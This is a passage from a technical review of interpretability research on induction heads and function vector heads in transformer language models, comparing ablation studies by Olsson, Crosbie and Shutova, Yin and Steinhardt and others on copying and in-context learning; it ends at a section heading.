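where *W* is the matrix with which the earlier head writes, *R* is the matrix with which the later head reads, and the bars measure the overall size of a matrix. The value is high when the later head reads from the directions into which the earlier one writes. In GPT-2 small, a single previous-token head in layer 4 had the strongest connection of this kind to every one of the five induction heads.

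GPT-2 may have a second way to copy earlier text. Olsson and colleagues saw signs that an earlier head finds the first "Mira" and passes on its position, and that the induction head then attends to the token after it. A model with both methods could still copy without its previous-token head.

### The prefix-matching score

To find induction heads, researchers give the model a random sequence of tokens followed by an exact repeat. They then measure how much of its attention each head pays to the token that an induction head should read. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, calculate this prefix-matching score as

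$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{t=1}^{N-1} a_{N+t,\;t+1}$$

where *N* is the length of the sequence before the repeat and $a_{i,j}$ is the attention from position *i* to position *j*. For the sequence P Q R P Q R, *N* is 3. The score is the average of two numbers, the attention from the second P to the first Q and from the second Q to the first R. A perfect induction head scores 1.

*Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2024) identifies induction heads by scoring each attention head on a sequence of 50 random tokens repeated four times and averaging the scores over five such sequences. In Llama-3-8B, about 3% of heads scored 0.3 or more, and the highest scored 0.98.

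The prefix-matching score doesn't measure copying. Olsson and colleagues found a few heads in their larger models that attend to the right token but make the model less likely to predict it. A ranking by prefix matching alone can include such heads, and removing them could partly offset the damage from removing real induction heads.

### The first ablations

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models and removed single heads more than 50,000 times. The ablations covered small models with one to six layers and 12 heads per layer. Some had only attention heads, while others also had feed-forward networks.

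Olsson and colleagues used the token-loss difference to measure how much better a model predicts tokens late in a text than early in it. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, measured in nats. They subtracted the loss on the 500th token from the loss on the 50th. In trained models with more than one layer, the difference was about 0.4 nats, so these models typically gave the 500th token about 1.5 times the probability they gave the 50th.

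Removing induction heads reduced this difference, and in the attention-only models these heads appeared to account for almost all of it. Olsson and colleagues trusted the attention-only result most because any benefit from earlier text in these models must be a sum of contributions from heads. In models with feed-forward networks, the benefit can also come from heads and feed-forward networks working together, so the effect of removing a head is a less reliable guide to its importance. They therefore rated the evidence that induction heads account for most of the benefit as strong for attention-only models and medium for small models with feed-forward networks.

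"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports no ablations for its full-scale models, which have up to 13 billion parameters. Its evidence for these models is mainly that induction heads form early in training, in the same short period in which the token-loss difference rises from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats. Later studies dispute that induction heads are the main cause of in-context learning, the ability to do a new task from examples in the prompt.

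The experiment did not identify any ability that survived the removal of induction heads. Removing them would also reduce the token-loss difference to zero if it made the model equally bad at predicting every token. The best evidence against this explanation is that removing other kinds of head from the attention-only models had little effect on the measure. The measure also does not capture everything a model does with earlier text. It was about the same for a two-layer model as for the largest one, because large models gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens.

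Induction can also make predictions worse. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, "Mrs" is followed by "Dursley" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears. The models predicted this "Potter" less well after induction heads formed. Removing one induction head from a six-layer model even increased the token-loss difference.

### Copying a random string

Wang tested copying in GPT-2 small with prompts made of a block of 128 random tokens followed by a copy of that block. Wang measured the induction gain, which is the average loss on the first block minus the average loss on the second. If the model copies well, its loss on the second block is low and the gain is large.

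Wang replaced the outputs of the five induction heads with their averages over ordinary text, and the gain fell by 60.8%. Most of the rest of the copying depended on heads that don't behave like induction heads. Wang had grouped the heads by the connections between their weights, and all five induction heads fell in one group of 30. Removing the whole group cut the gain by 94.7%, while removing random sets of heads, matched by layer, cut it by a median of 1.9% across five sets. Removing any one of the other 25 heads had almost no effect, so they probably duplicate one another or act as backups. The group also makes up a fifth of the model's heads and includes two known for a different job, supplying a person's name at the end of a sentence.

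The only check on whether the model's other abilities survived was the loss on ordinary text. A second experiment by Wang shows why such a check is needed. Wang deleted two of the 4,096 directions in the residual stream of Pythia-6.9B, an open model, and the induction gain fell by 89.5%. But the loss on ordinary text rose by 8.6 nats, so the typical probability of the right token fell by a factor of about 5,400. The model had lost nearly all its abilities, including copying. Deleting two random directions had almost no effect on either measure.

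### Learning a pattern from examples

Olsson and colleagues noticed that a few induction heads in their largest model matched categories as well as exact tokens, but they did not remove those heads to see whether the model needed them. Crosbie and Shutova ran this kind of removal test on two larger models, Llama-3-8B (1,024 heads) and InternLM2-20B (2,304 heads). They ranked the heads by prefix-matching score and removed the top 1% or 3% (about 10 or 31 heads in Llama-3-8B).

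They used mean ablation, with averages taken over 500 long samples of written and spoken English. For comparison, they removed equal numbers of randomly chosen heads from the same layers, using three random draws and three selections of examples.

In the first group of tasks, the model received labelled sequences and had to label a new one. In the letter repetition task, sequences such as "X H X H" had the label "Foo" and random letters had the label "Bar". Other tasks used sequences such as "V D D D" (recursion) or "X B V B X" (centre-embedding), or pairs of words from fixed categories, such as a fruit and an animal. The labels are arbitrary, so without examples the intact models scored about 50% on the two-label tasks, no better than guessing.

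The table gives the accuracy of Llama-3-8B in per cent. The model saw 20 examples in the four-label task and ten in the others.

| Task | Intact | Top 1% removed | Random 1% removed | Top 3% removed | Random 3% removed | Top 3% with pattern blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter repetition | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 | 58.7 |
| Recursion | 91.5 | 67.9 | 86.5 | 52.9 | 84.6 | 58.9 |
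| Centre-embedding | 80.4 | 53.0 | 74.6 | 50.7 | 71.5 | 52.3 |
| Word pairs, two labels | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 | 82.2 |
| Word pairs, four labels | 78.3 | 55.2 | 76.5 | 40.8 | 71.4 | 45.2 |

On letter repetition, removing the top 3% of heads eliminated 96% of the model's advantage over guessing. Removing random heads still eliminated 28%. On the two-label word task, the intact model was close to its ceiling, which masked the effect of the smaller lesion. With five examples instead of ten, the intact model scored 83.1%, and the same lesion lowered its score by 11 points.

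The word tasks also show that exact copying does not fully explain these heads. When the question was "mango shark", no example contained "mango", so the model had no earlier occurrence to find. One high-scoring head attended from a fruit to words that had followed other fruits. This resembles the behaviour of concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of a whole word instead of its next token.

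Removing heads reduced InternLM2-20B's accuracy less. On letter repetition, its accuracy fell from 88.1% to 73.4% with the top 1% of heads removed and to 72.5% with the top 3% removed. Removing random heads instead lowered it to 86.9% and 84.1%, respectively. On word pairs with four labels, removing the top 3% lowered accuracy from 77.3% to 41.3%, while removing random heads lowered it only to 73.1%.

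Crosbie and Shutova then kept the heads but blocked only the positions that an induction head should read, which are those just after an earlier item of the same kind as the current one. In the letter tasks, they applied this only to labels, colons and line breaks. Blocking these positions did nearly as much damage as removing the heads in the letter tasks, and clearly less in the two-label word task (last column of the table).

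In InternLM2-20B, blocking did more harm than removal. Blocking the top 3% of heads lowered accuracy on letter repetition to 61.2%, while removing them lowered it to 72.5%. Crosbie and Shutova conclude that these heads depend on their usual pattern. Another likely reason is that blocking can make a head pass on misleading information. The experiment had no control that blocked random heads from reading the same positions, so it cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

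The main results also held under zero ablation. Removing the top 3% of heads from Llama-3-8B reduced accuracy on letter repetition to 54.3%, while removing random heads left it practically unchanged at 91.2%. The random heads in this experiment could come from any layer except the last. Part of the 11.6-point loss in the earlier control may therefore reflect the importance of the layers that contain induction heads.

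These tasks do not show that any other ability survived, because the intact model could not do them without examples.

### A loss of the pattern or a preference for one label

A damaged model can score about 50% either by choosing labels at random or by giving the same label every time. Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, distinguished these cases by reporting accuracy for each kind of sequence. They used versions of the same tasks with ten examples and set the attention weights of the top 3% of heads in Llama-3.1-8B to zero.

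Accuracy on sequences with a pattern fell by 75 to 77 points in the letter tasks and by 53 and 63 points in the two word tasks. Accuracy on sequences without a pattern rose in all five tasks, by 3 to 38 points. The damaged model was much more likely to answer "Bar".

Much of the loss could therefore come from a shift towards one label. A model that always answers "Bar" scores 50% even if a pattern still slightly raises the probability of "Foo". Comparing the probabilities of the two labels for each sequence would show whether the model can still distinguish the two kinds of sequence.

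Some of the damage was also more general. When Doan and colleagues removed more heads, Llama-3.1-8B began to produce broken output in the letter tasks. They could see this because they counted whatever token the model wrote next as its answer. Crosbie and Shutova compared only the probabilities of the permitted labels, so their method always yields an answer, even from a model that would have written nonsense.

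The higher accuracy on random letters is not an ability that survived, since a bias towards "Bar" is enough to produce it.

### Ordinary language tasks

Crosbie and Shutova also used tasks that a model can attempt without examples, and for these they measured zero-shot accuracy (accuracy with no examples in the prompt) after the ablation. The tasks included judging whether a film review is positive (SST-2), whether a sentence expresses an opinion (SUBJ), whether one statement follows from another (RTE) and whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences (WIC). They also included answering yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) and recognising hate speech (ETHOS).

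Each cell gives the accuracy of Llama-3-8B in per cent, first with no examples and then with ten.

| Task | Intact | Top 3% removed | Random 3% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.4 / 94.6 | 93.0 / 93.7 | 91.9 / 94.4 |
| BoolQ | 77.8 / 79.6 | 75.7 / 69.9 | 70.5 / 75.6 |
| RTE | 71.1 / 79.4 | 66.4 / 67.8 | 71.5 / 74.9 |
| ETHOS | 70.0 / 80.2 | 66.8 / 80.6 | 70.0 / 77.9 |
| SUBJ | 52.6 / 74.7 | 50.6 / 60.3 | 53.3 / 69.9 |
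| WIC | 51.4 / 61.6 | 50.5 / 55.8 | 51.2 / 58.2 |

In several tasks, removing induction heads brought the accuracy with ten examples close to the accuracy with none. On RTE, the gain from the examples fell from 8.3 points to 1.4. On SUBJ, it fell from 22.1 points but was still 9.7. But on ETHOS, the examples helped slightly more after the removal.

Crosbie and Shutova report the lost benefit as a percentage, which can make small changes look large. Removing the top 1% of heads reduced the benefit on SST-2 by 113%, but ten examples had added only 2.2 points.

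On SUBJ and WIC, the intact model's zero-shot accuracy was barely above 50%, so the small changes after the heads were removed do not show that an ability survived. SST-2 and BoolQ provide better evidence, since zero-shot accuracy stayed within about two points of the intact model's. On RTE, accuracy fell by 4.7 points zero-shot and 11.6 points with ten examples, so the damage was less selective.

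On BoolQ, the model scored higher without its induction heads than without random heads when given no examples, but lower when given ten. Under zero ablation, this reversal appeared again, though not in InternLM2-20B. However, the scores for random heads are averages over three unrelated sets, and ten examples had improved the intact model's score by only 1.8 points. These results hint that some heads matter more for answering without examples, but they do not yet show a double dissociation, because nobody has identified those heads.

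The strongest evidence of selectivity comes from changing the labels. With ten examples and the labels "Positive" and "Negative", removing the top 1% of heads lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy on SST-2 from 94.6% to 92.5%. With the labels "Foo" and "Bar", removing the same heads lowered it from 94.0% to 70.7%, while removing random heads lowered it only to 93.0%. The damaged model could still judge the tone of a review, but it had trouble learning arbitrary labels from examples.

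InternLM2-20B did not show this pattern on SST-2, where its accuracy with arbitrary labels fell by less than a point, but it did on RTE. Removing the top 1% of induction heads lowered its RTE accuracy by 18.4 points with arbitrary labels and by 3.6 points with "Yes" and "No". This is good evidence for a single dissociation in both models, though on different tasks.

### Recalling a list in order

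In April 2026, Bajaj and colleagues borrowed a test from research on human memory. They gave a model 500 common words in random order, repeated a word from the middle of the list, and measured which word the model predicted next. They averaged the results over 5,000 random orders to cancel out associations between particular words.

A person who recalls one item from a list tends to continue with one of its neighbours. Bajaj and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, each in a base version and an instruction-tuned version (trained further to follow instructions). Five of the eight models showed a narrower preference than people do, clearly favouring the word that had come immediately after the repeated one. Both Llama versions showed almost no such preference, and the base version of Mistral preferred to repeat the same word again.

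Removing heads with high prefix-matching scores reduced the preference. In the instruction-tuned Mistral, removing 100 of them lowered the probability of the following word from about 4.4% to 1.4%, while removing 100 random heads raised it to 6.9%. Random removal raised this probability in every model except the base version of Gemma. Some of the other heads may therefore suppress copying in the intact model, so removing them may let the induction heads have more effect.

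In the base version of Gemma, removing 100 induction heads lowered the probability from 7.1% to 0.2%, but removing 100 random heads also lowered it to 0.5%. The drop after such a large lesion is therefore weak evidence about induction heads in particular.

In a second test, the models had to reproduce a list of 14 letters in order, after seeing earlier lists as examples. Only Llama and Qwen learned to do this reliably. Bajaj and colleagues measured how often a model followed a recalled letter with the correct next one. The instruction-tuned Llama did so 98% of the time when intact, 28% without 50 induction heads and 90% without 50 random heads. The instruction-tuned Qwen did so 0% of the time without 50 induction heads and 100% without 50 random heads.

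Results for the base Llama were less consistent. It scored 54% with 25 induction heads removed and 46% with 25 random heads removed, although removing 10, 50 or 100 induction heads lowered its score more than removing as many random ones. The random heads were not matched to the induction heads by layer. The choice of induction heads may also have been less precise than in other studies, because the average induction score over all heads in this model was 0.34. Crosbie and Shutova found that only about 3% of heads reached 0.3 in the closely related Llama-3-8B.

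Bajaj and colleagues tested no other in-context tasks, so their experiments show that ordered recall suffers but not which abilities survive.

### More repetition or less

Removing the six strongest induction heads from GPT-2 small made its output more repetitive, even though induction heads promote copying. Removing other heads made the output very slightly less repetitive. The increase in repetition was largest when three to five induction heads were removed, and smaller when more were removed. The increase also appeared in GPT-2 medium, but was weaker.

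Doan and colleagues took 100 texts in which Llama-3.1-8B had begun to repeat a phrase, and removed heads at the point where the repetition started. Removing the top 3% of induction heads sharply reduced the number of repetitive texts, but removing a larger share brought some of the repetition back. Removing random heads also reduced repetition to some extent. All 100 texts were repetitive to begin with, so the number could only fall, and almost any disturbance might have broken some of the loops.

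The two experiments also measured repetition differently. Doan and colleagues counted a text as repetitive if the same ten tokens occurred three times at regular intervals. An induction head helps to continue this kind of loop, because each token in the phrase has appeared before and the head can copy the token that followed it. The GPT-2 experiment counted tokens that recurred within a short stretch of text, which can happen even when no phrase is copied.

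The list experiment suggests how losing induction heads could cause this second kind of repetition. When their induction heads were removed, Llama and the base version of Mistral gave more probability to the most recent word. Without the heads that point to the next word, a model may repeat the current one instead.

General damage is another possible explanation, at least for large lesions, since removing a single universal head can also make a model repeat the same sentence. The GPT-2 experiment cannot rule this out because it did not test whether other abilities survived.

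## Induction heads compared with heads that carry the task

Crosbie and Shutova found that Llama-3-8B had trouble learning arbitrary labels from examples after they removed the heads with the highest induction scores. But some of those heads may also have been function vector heads, whose output encodes which task the examples in the prompt demonstrate. In that case, the trouble might have little to do with the copying that induction heads do.

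### The function vector score

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, began with a test on GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters and 448 heads. They averaged the residual stream at the final position after layer 12 across prompts that taught antonyms by example, then added this average to prompts that contained a new word and no examples. GPT-J answered with the antonym 24.3% of the time, so the average must have carried some information about the task.

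To find the heads that supply this information, they scored each head in three steps.

1. Run the model on many prompts with correct examples, such as "hot: cold, tall: short, early: late, empty:", and average the head's output at the final position.
2. Shuffle the answers, as in "hot: late, tall: cold, early: short, empty:". The examples no longer show what the task is, so the model is less likely to answer "full".
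3. Run the shuffled prompt again with the head's output replaced by its average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of "full" rises.

If that probability rises from 5% to 9%, the head scores 0.04 on this prompt. The function vector score is the average over all prompts and tasks:

$$S_{FV}(h) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} \frac{1}{|\tilde P_t|} \sum_{\tilde p \in \tilde P_t} \Big[ P(y \mid \tilde p;\; a_h := \bar a_h^{\,t}) - P(y \mid \tilde p) \Big]$$

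Here *T* is the set of tasks, $\tilde P_t$ the set of shuffled prompts for task *t*, *y* the right answer, $a_h$ the head's output and $\bar a_h^{\,t}$ its average over the correct prompts. Because that average covers many different words, it contains little information specific to "empty" or "full". It mainly keeps what the correct prompts have in common. The shuffled prompt already has the same layout, so a high score suggests that the average contains information about the task.

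The function vector for a task is the sum of the average outputs of the best-scoring heads (ten in GPT-J). Todd and colleagues tested function vectors for six tasks, using only questions that GPT-J could answer when given ten correct examples. Adding the vector raised accuracy from 39.1% to 90.8% on prompts with shuffled answers, and from 5.5% to 57.5% on prompts with no examples. The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J completed 'When I think of the word "x", it usually means' with the antonym 0.3% of the time without the vector and 67.7% of the time with it. Vectors added in late layers had much less effect, which suggests that a function vector triggers later computations that produce the answer, rather than containing the answer itself.

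The ten heads in GPT-J read mostly from the answers in the examples. An induction head would do much the same, since at the last colon it should read the tokens that followed earlier colons. But some of the ten did not behave like induction heads on other texts with repeated tokens.

### Two rankings of the same heads

Yin and Steinhardt calculated both scores for every head in 12 models: seven sizes of Pythia from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, four sizes of GPT-2, and Llama-2-7B. The smallest model has 48 heads. Their induction score was the prefix-matching score, averaged over 1,000 random strings.

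In seven models, the top 2% of induction heads and the top 2% of function vector heads did not overlap. In the other five, the overlap was 5 to 15%. The sets are small, so the lack of overlap is not decisive. In Pythia-6.9B, each set has about 20 heads, and two random sets of that size would share 0.4 heads on average, so zero overlap is unsurprising. In Pythia-70M, each set has only one head.

In most of the models, the top function vector heads have higher induction scores than 90 to 95% of all heads, and the top induction heads have similarly high function vector scores. Removing the strongest induction heads is therefore likely to remove some fairly strong function vector heads too.

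Yin and Steinhardt then removed between 1% and 20% of heads by mean ablation, using averages over their task prompts. They measured few-shot accuracy (accuracy with examples in the prompt) on the 19 tasks they had set aside for testing. Eleven came from the collection by Todd and colleagues, four were variants of tasks in it, and four required the model to track which item belonged with which. Each task had 100 prompts with ten examples. They also measured the token-loss difference on 10,000 texts, again by comparing the 50th and 500th tokens.

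### Ablation with exclusion

Yin and Steinhardt removed the top heads on each list and found that removing function vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing induction heads, which reduced it more than removing random heads. As they removed more heads, the accuracies for function vector heads and induction heads converged, partly because longer lists share more heads.

Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the experiment, this time sparing the top heads of the other type. To remove 5% of the heads in Pythia-6.9B as induction heads, for example, they would remove the 51 heads with the highest induction scores, skipping any of the 20 strongest function vector heads (the top 2%). In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads in this way harmed few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads while sparing the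 top induction heads still did serious harm. They conclude that most of the earlier damage from removing induction heads came from heads that serve both functions.

The two lesions can still share heads, because exclusion spares only the top 2% of heads of the other type. Removing 20% of heads from Pythia-6.9B means removing about 205, and two random sets of that size would share around 40. The experiment also can't rule out that induction heads act as a backup. If either type were enough for a task, removing induction heads while keeping the best function vector heads would not change performance.

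The results for the token-loss difference were the opposite, at least in the larger models. The table summarises how both measures depended on model size.

| Parameters | Few-shot accuracy | Token-loss difference |
|---|---|---|
| 70 million | Both lesions do similar harm | Neither lesion clearly differs from random removal |
| 345 million to 1 billion | Removing function vector heads does more harm | Removing induction heads does more harm |
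| Over 1 billion | Removing function vector heads does much more harm | Removing induction heads does more harm, by a shrinking margin |

### Does the crossed pattern amount to a double dissociation?

In the models with at least 345 million parameters, the model without function vector heads does worse on few-shot tasks than the model without induction heads, but better on the token-loss difference. The general ranking of the lesions also held when Yin and Steinhardt set each head's output to zero or replaced it with another head's output.

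The evidence on effect sizes is less satisfactory. Yin and Steinhardt plot them as curves rather than giving a number for each model. As models grow, the advantage of function vector heads on few-shot tasks increases, while the advantage of induction heads on the token-loss difference shrinks. The paper's summary, that each type of head strongly affects one measure and not the other, therefore oversimplifies the results for the largest models. The smallest models show no double dissociation. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that Pythia-70M may be too small to develop function vector heads, since its scores were very low. But Llama-2-7B also had low scores, and they have no firm explanation for this.

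The few-shot test also favors the function vector ranking, which selects heads by how much they improve answers to few-shot prompts. The induction ranking only measures whether a head attends to the right token in a random string. Even with new tasks, the final test closely resembles the one used to select function vector heads. A fairer comparison would choose induction heads by how much each contributes to copying.

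A more serious difficulty is that the token-loss difference does not measure an ability in the way few-shot accuracy does. It is one loss minus another, so damage that raises both equally leaves it unchanged. Suppose two lesions have the following effects, in nats.

| State of the model | Loss at token 50 | Loss at token 500 | Token-loss difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 3.00 | 2.60 | 0.40 |
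| Without function vector heads | 3.30 | 2.90 | 0.40 |
| Without induction heads | 3.05 | 2.80 | 0.25 |

In this invented case, removing function vector heads worsens the model's prediction of both tokens more than removing induction heads does, yet the token-loss difference changes only when induction heads are removed. Olsson and colleagues noticed that removing most other heads seemed, if anything, to increase this difference, perhaps because a model that is worse at ordinary prediction has more to gain from earlier text. Inferring separate resources from a crossed result depends on damage never improving performance, which does not hold for this measure.

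In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) found something close to the invented case in real models. They trained three models with 36 layers of computation on the same 100 billion tokens. The first was an ordinary transformer with three billion parameters. The second, the grown model, started with four layers and gained more during training by duplicating existing ones. The third, the looped model, ran one block of eight layers twice. The researchers removed heads with exclusion, as Yin and Steinhardt had. In all three models, function vector heads mattered more for 19 few-shot tasks, and induction heads mattered more for the token-loss difference.

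Kapl and colleagues also measured the increase in loss at each position with 9% of heads removed. Removing function vector heads did more harm early in the text, apart from the first few tokens, and the harm then levelled off. Removing induction heads did more and more harm as the text went on, but in the ordinary model this harm never caught up with the harm from removing function vector heads. Function vector heads therefore remained more important in that model for predicting late tokens as well as for few-shot tasks. The ordinary model shows no crossed result on these two measures, and the crossing in its token-loss difference comes from the subtraction.

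The grown and looped models give better evidence. In both, removing induction heads eventually harmed late-token prediction more, while removing function vector heads still harmed few-shot performance more. A single shared resource cannot easily explain this, since both measures get worse with damage, as expected. But both models have unusual designs that make them rely more on induction heads, by several measures, so the result may not hold for standard transformers.

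### What the token-loss difference measures

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, changed the training instead of removing heads afterwards. They trained two models, with a billion parameters each, on the same text. One learned from every token, while the training objective for the other, called Hapax, excluded the 31.7% of tokens that an induction head could have predicted from an earlier pair. This made the training signal for copying much weaker, and Hapax's accuracy on repeated random strings was 66% below the ordinary model's.

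In Hapax, the token-loss difference got worse over training. Yet on 34 few-shot tasks that require more than copying an item from the question, such as naming a capital city, Hapax scored 19.5% and the ordinary model 20.6%. Some right answers appeared among the examples, where a model could copy them. When Şahin and colleagues prevented this, Hapax scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%. When they recalculated the token-loss difference using only tokens that exact copying could not predict, the two models no longer differed reliably.

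The usual token-loss difference therefore mostly reflects copying. This makes the crossed pattern easier to interpret: induction heads support copying earlier text, and function vector heads support tasks that copying cannot solve. It also suggests that averaging over few-shot tasks may hide a need for induction in some of them. When the task was to pick the first of five listed words, the ordinary model scored 95.6% and Hapax 17.1%. Yin and Steinhardt plot each of their 19 tasks separately but base their main claim on the average.

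The two measures can also move in opposite directions within one model. As Kapl and colleagues trained their models, few-shot performance improved while the token-loss difference fell, because predictions improved more for early tokens than for late ones.

### Earlier results that credited induction heads

Yin and Steinhardt give three reasons why earlier studies saw induction heads as the main source of in-context learning. The most important, in their view, is that some studies used the token-loss difference instead of few-shot accuracy. Earlier ablations also had not controlled for the correlation between the two types of head. Finally, some studies used very small models, in which the two types matter about equally for few-shot accuracy.

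This explains the conclusions of Olsson and colleagues fairly well, but only the correlation could explain those of Crosbie and Shutova, who measured few-shot accuracy in models with 8 and 20 billion parameters. The top 1% or 3% of induction heads they removed may well have included important function vector heads. Their blocking experiment does not separate the two kinds of head, because it stopped heads from reading tokens such as the labels in the examples, which function vector heads also read. Repeating both experiments with exclusion would test this directly. The letter tasks are especially worth repeating, since Yin and Steinhardt tested natural-language tasks and not arbitrary labels for patterns of letters.

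Few-shot accuracy also combines at least two abilities: recognising which labels are possible, and learning which label belongs to which input. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) separate the two in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*. They score a head for recognition by how strongly its output points towards the labels as a group, and for learning by how far it favours the right label over the others. In Llama-3-8B, the top 10% of induction heads ranked around the top 20% for recognition, but only around the middle for learning. Yang and colleagues conclude that induction heads help mainly by identifying the possible labels.

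That could explain why Doan and colleagues got broken output when they removed many induction heads. It cannot fully explain the losses that Crosbie and Shutova measured, because they compared only the probabilities of the permitted labels. A model that had lost only the ability to identify which labels were possible would have scored as well as before.

Heads other than function vector heads can also carry a task. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) describes an experiment in which every sum in the examples is one too high, such as 2 + 3 = 6. After 16 examples, the intact model followed this rule 86% of the time. With six heads removed, none of them function vector heads, it gave the ordinary sum every time. The model had lost the new rule but could still add, which is a clear single dissociation within one prompt.

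### Heads that change during training

Yin and Steinhardt also scored heads at eight points in the training of the seven Pythia models. Strong induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 steps, and function vector heads after about 16,000. Many function vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, which fell as their function vector scores rose, but no head changed from a function vector head to an induction head.

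Yin and Steinhardt favour the explanation that induction is a simpler early stage from which some heads develop the more effective function vector mechanism. This does not account for the function vector heads that never had high induction scores. Another explanation is that the heads whose induction scores fall combine induction with some other mechanism, and score lower only because they attend to more varied things. Yin and Steinhardt doubt this, because removing function vector heads with no notable induction score still does serious harm.

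A head's induction score may also fall for reasons unrelated to function vectors. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) tracked induction heads through the training of three models with about a billion parameters and found that the set of heads performing induction changed substantially. If heads often gain and lose the induction pattern, some heads that later become function vector heads will have shown it earlier by coincidence.

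Hapax tests more directly whether induction has to come first. It had one head with a prefix-matching score above 0.8, while the ordinary model had 12 out of 128. It still developed function vector heads, and Şahin and colleagues found that these mattered more for its few-shot performance than the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores. When the right answer could not appear among the examples, both models began to learn the few-shot tasks at about the same point in training. A large set of strong induction heads therefore does not have to come first, though a weaker form of induction might have to. A stricter version of Hapax, whose accuracy on repeated strings was 89% below the ordinary model's, scored only 10.9% on the 34 tasks. It also learned from less than half of the tokens, so the lower score may have little to do with copying.

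Two heads with a shared history can still have separate functions once training ends, because an ablation tests only the finished model. A shared input matters more. When Şahin and colleagues removed the two strongest previous-token heads from the ordinary model, its few-shot accuracy fell almost to zero. Induction heads depend on previous-token heads, and function vector heads may too, but general damage to the model could also explain such a large loss. The same kind of removal did less harm in Hapax.

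How separate the two types are also depends on what counts as induction. Symbolic induction heads continue an abstract pattern instead of repeating a particular token. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) cites earlier work in which these heads largely overlapped with function vector heads. Its own experiment, on Gemma-2-2B, used ABA and ABB patterns. Without examples, adding a function vector raised accuracy from 1% to 86% on ABA and from 11% to 89% on ABB. With seven symbolic induction heads zeroed, the vector still raised accuracy to 89% on ABB, but only to 65% on ABA. The vector could therefore replace the output of these heads completely for ABB and partly for ABA. The case for separate types is strongest for induction heads that copy exact tokens. Concept induction heads copy meanings, and *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) removes them separately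 from heads that copy tokens.

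## Copying exact tokens versus copying meanings

A model that translates "pommes de terre" into "potatoes" cannot copy the French token by token, because the two phrases have different tokens and different numbers of them. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* proposes that language models have two mechanisms for copying. Token induction heads, which Olsson and colleagues described, promote the next token, while concept induction heads copy the meaning of a whole word or name. If each mechanism has its own heads, removing the token induction heads should destroy exact copying, and removing the concept induction heads should destroy translation. A team led by Sheridan Feucht at Northeastern University tested this in Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B, four open models with 1,024 heads each.

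### The two copying scores

"Waxwing", a bird's name, consists of three tokens: "w", "ax" and "wing". A head that copies only the next token would make "w" more likely. A head that copies the whole word should also make "ax" more likely one step later, and the concept copying score measures this later effect.

Suppose a prompt contains the random words "lamp of seven", then "waxwing", then a line break and "lamp of seven w". The model can predict "ax" by looking back at the bird. The researchers made a corrupted version of each such prompt by replacing everything before the line break with other random tokens, so that the bird no longer appeared. They then ran the corrupted prompt with a single change: at the second "seven", they replaced one head's output with its output from the original prompt. Researchers call this kind of replacement patching. The head's score is the resulting rise in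 the probability of "ax", averaged over many words:

$$S_{\text{concept}}(h) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\Big[P(c_2 \mid \tilde p_c;\; a_h := a_h^{\text{clean}}) - P(c_2 \mid \tilde p_c)\Big]$$

Here *C* is a set of 1,024 names, such as "Paul Chambers", and $c_2$ is the second token of the name. The corrupted prompt is $\tilde p_c$, and $a_h^{\text{clean}}$ is the head's output on the original prompt. The token copying score uses random tokens $r_1, r_2, \dots$ instead of a name and measures the rise in the probability of $r_1$, the next token.

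A head could also promote "ax" by copying any run of tokens, whether or not they form a word. To check for this, the researchers measured how much each head raised the probability of $r_2$, the second random token. In every model, the largest such effect was at most a third of the largest effect for names.

Concept-copying and token-copying scores were uncorrelated in Llama-3-8B and negatively correlated in the other three models, and few heads ranked near the top on both. Concept heads lie mostly in the early-middle layers, while token heads are more scattered and more often late. The scoring method accounts for part of this difference. The patched output sits at "seven", but the model predicts "ax" at the next position, so a head in a later layer has to move the information there. A head in the last layer therefore cannot score on concept copying, though it can on token copying.

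Individual concept scores are also very small. The top head in Llama-2-7B, in layer 14, raised the probability of the second token by only 0.0011, about ten times the score of the runner-up. When researchers remove dozens of concept heads, most of those heads have tiny measured effects.

### Where each kind of head reads

When Llama-2-7B is repeating the phrase "the windowpane" and has just written "the", its token heads read from "window", the next token, while its concept heads read from "ane", the last token of the word. Earlier research had found that models tend to store the meaning of a word or name at its last token, the first point at which they have processed all of it.

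To measure this, the researchers calculated each head's attention to the last token of an upcoming name and compared it with the head's attention to the next token in a random sequence. They weighted the attention by the size of the vector that the head would read from each position, because heads often attend to an unimportant token, such as the marker at the start of the prompt, but read almost nothing from it. In Llama-2-7B, the correlation was 0.44 between concept copying scores and attention to last tokens, and 0.63 between token copying scores and attention to next tokens. Both correlations were significant in all four models.

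Some heads copy both exact tokens and meanings. The head with the third-highest token copying score in Llama-2-7B also reads from "ane" in the example. The researchers suggest that such heads may copy the next "thing", whether that is a token or a word.

### Removing one kind at a time

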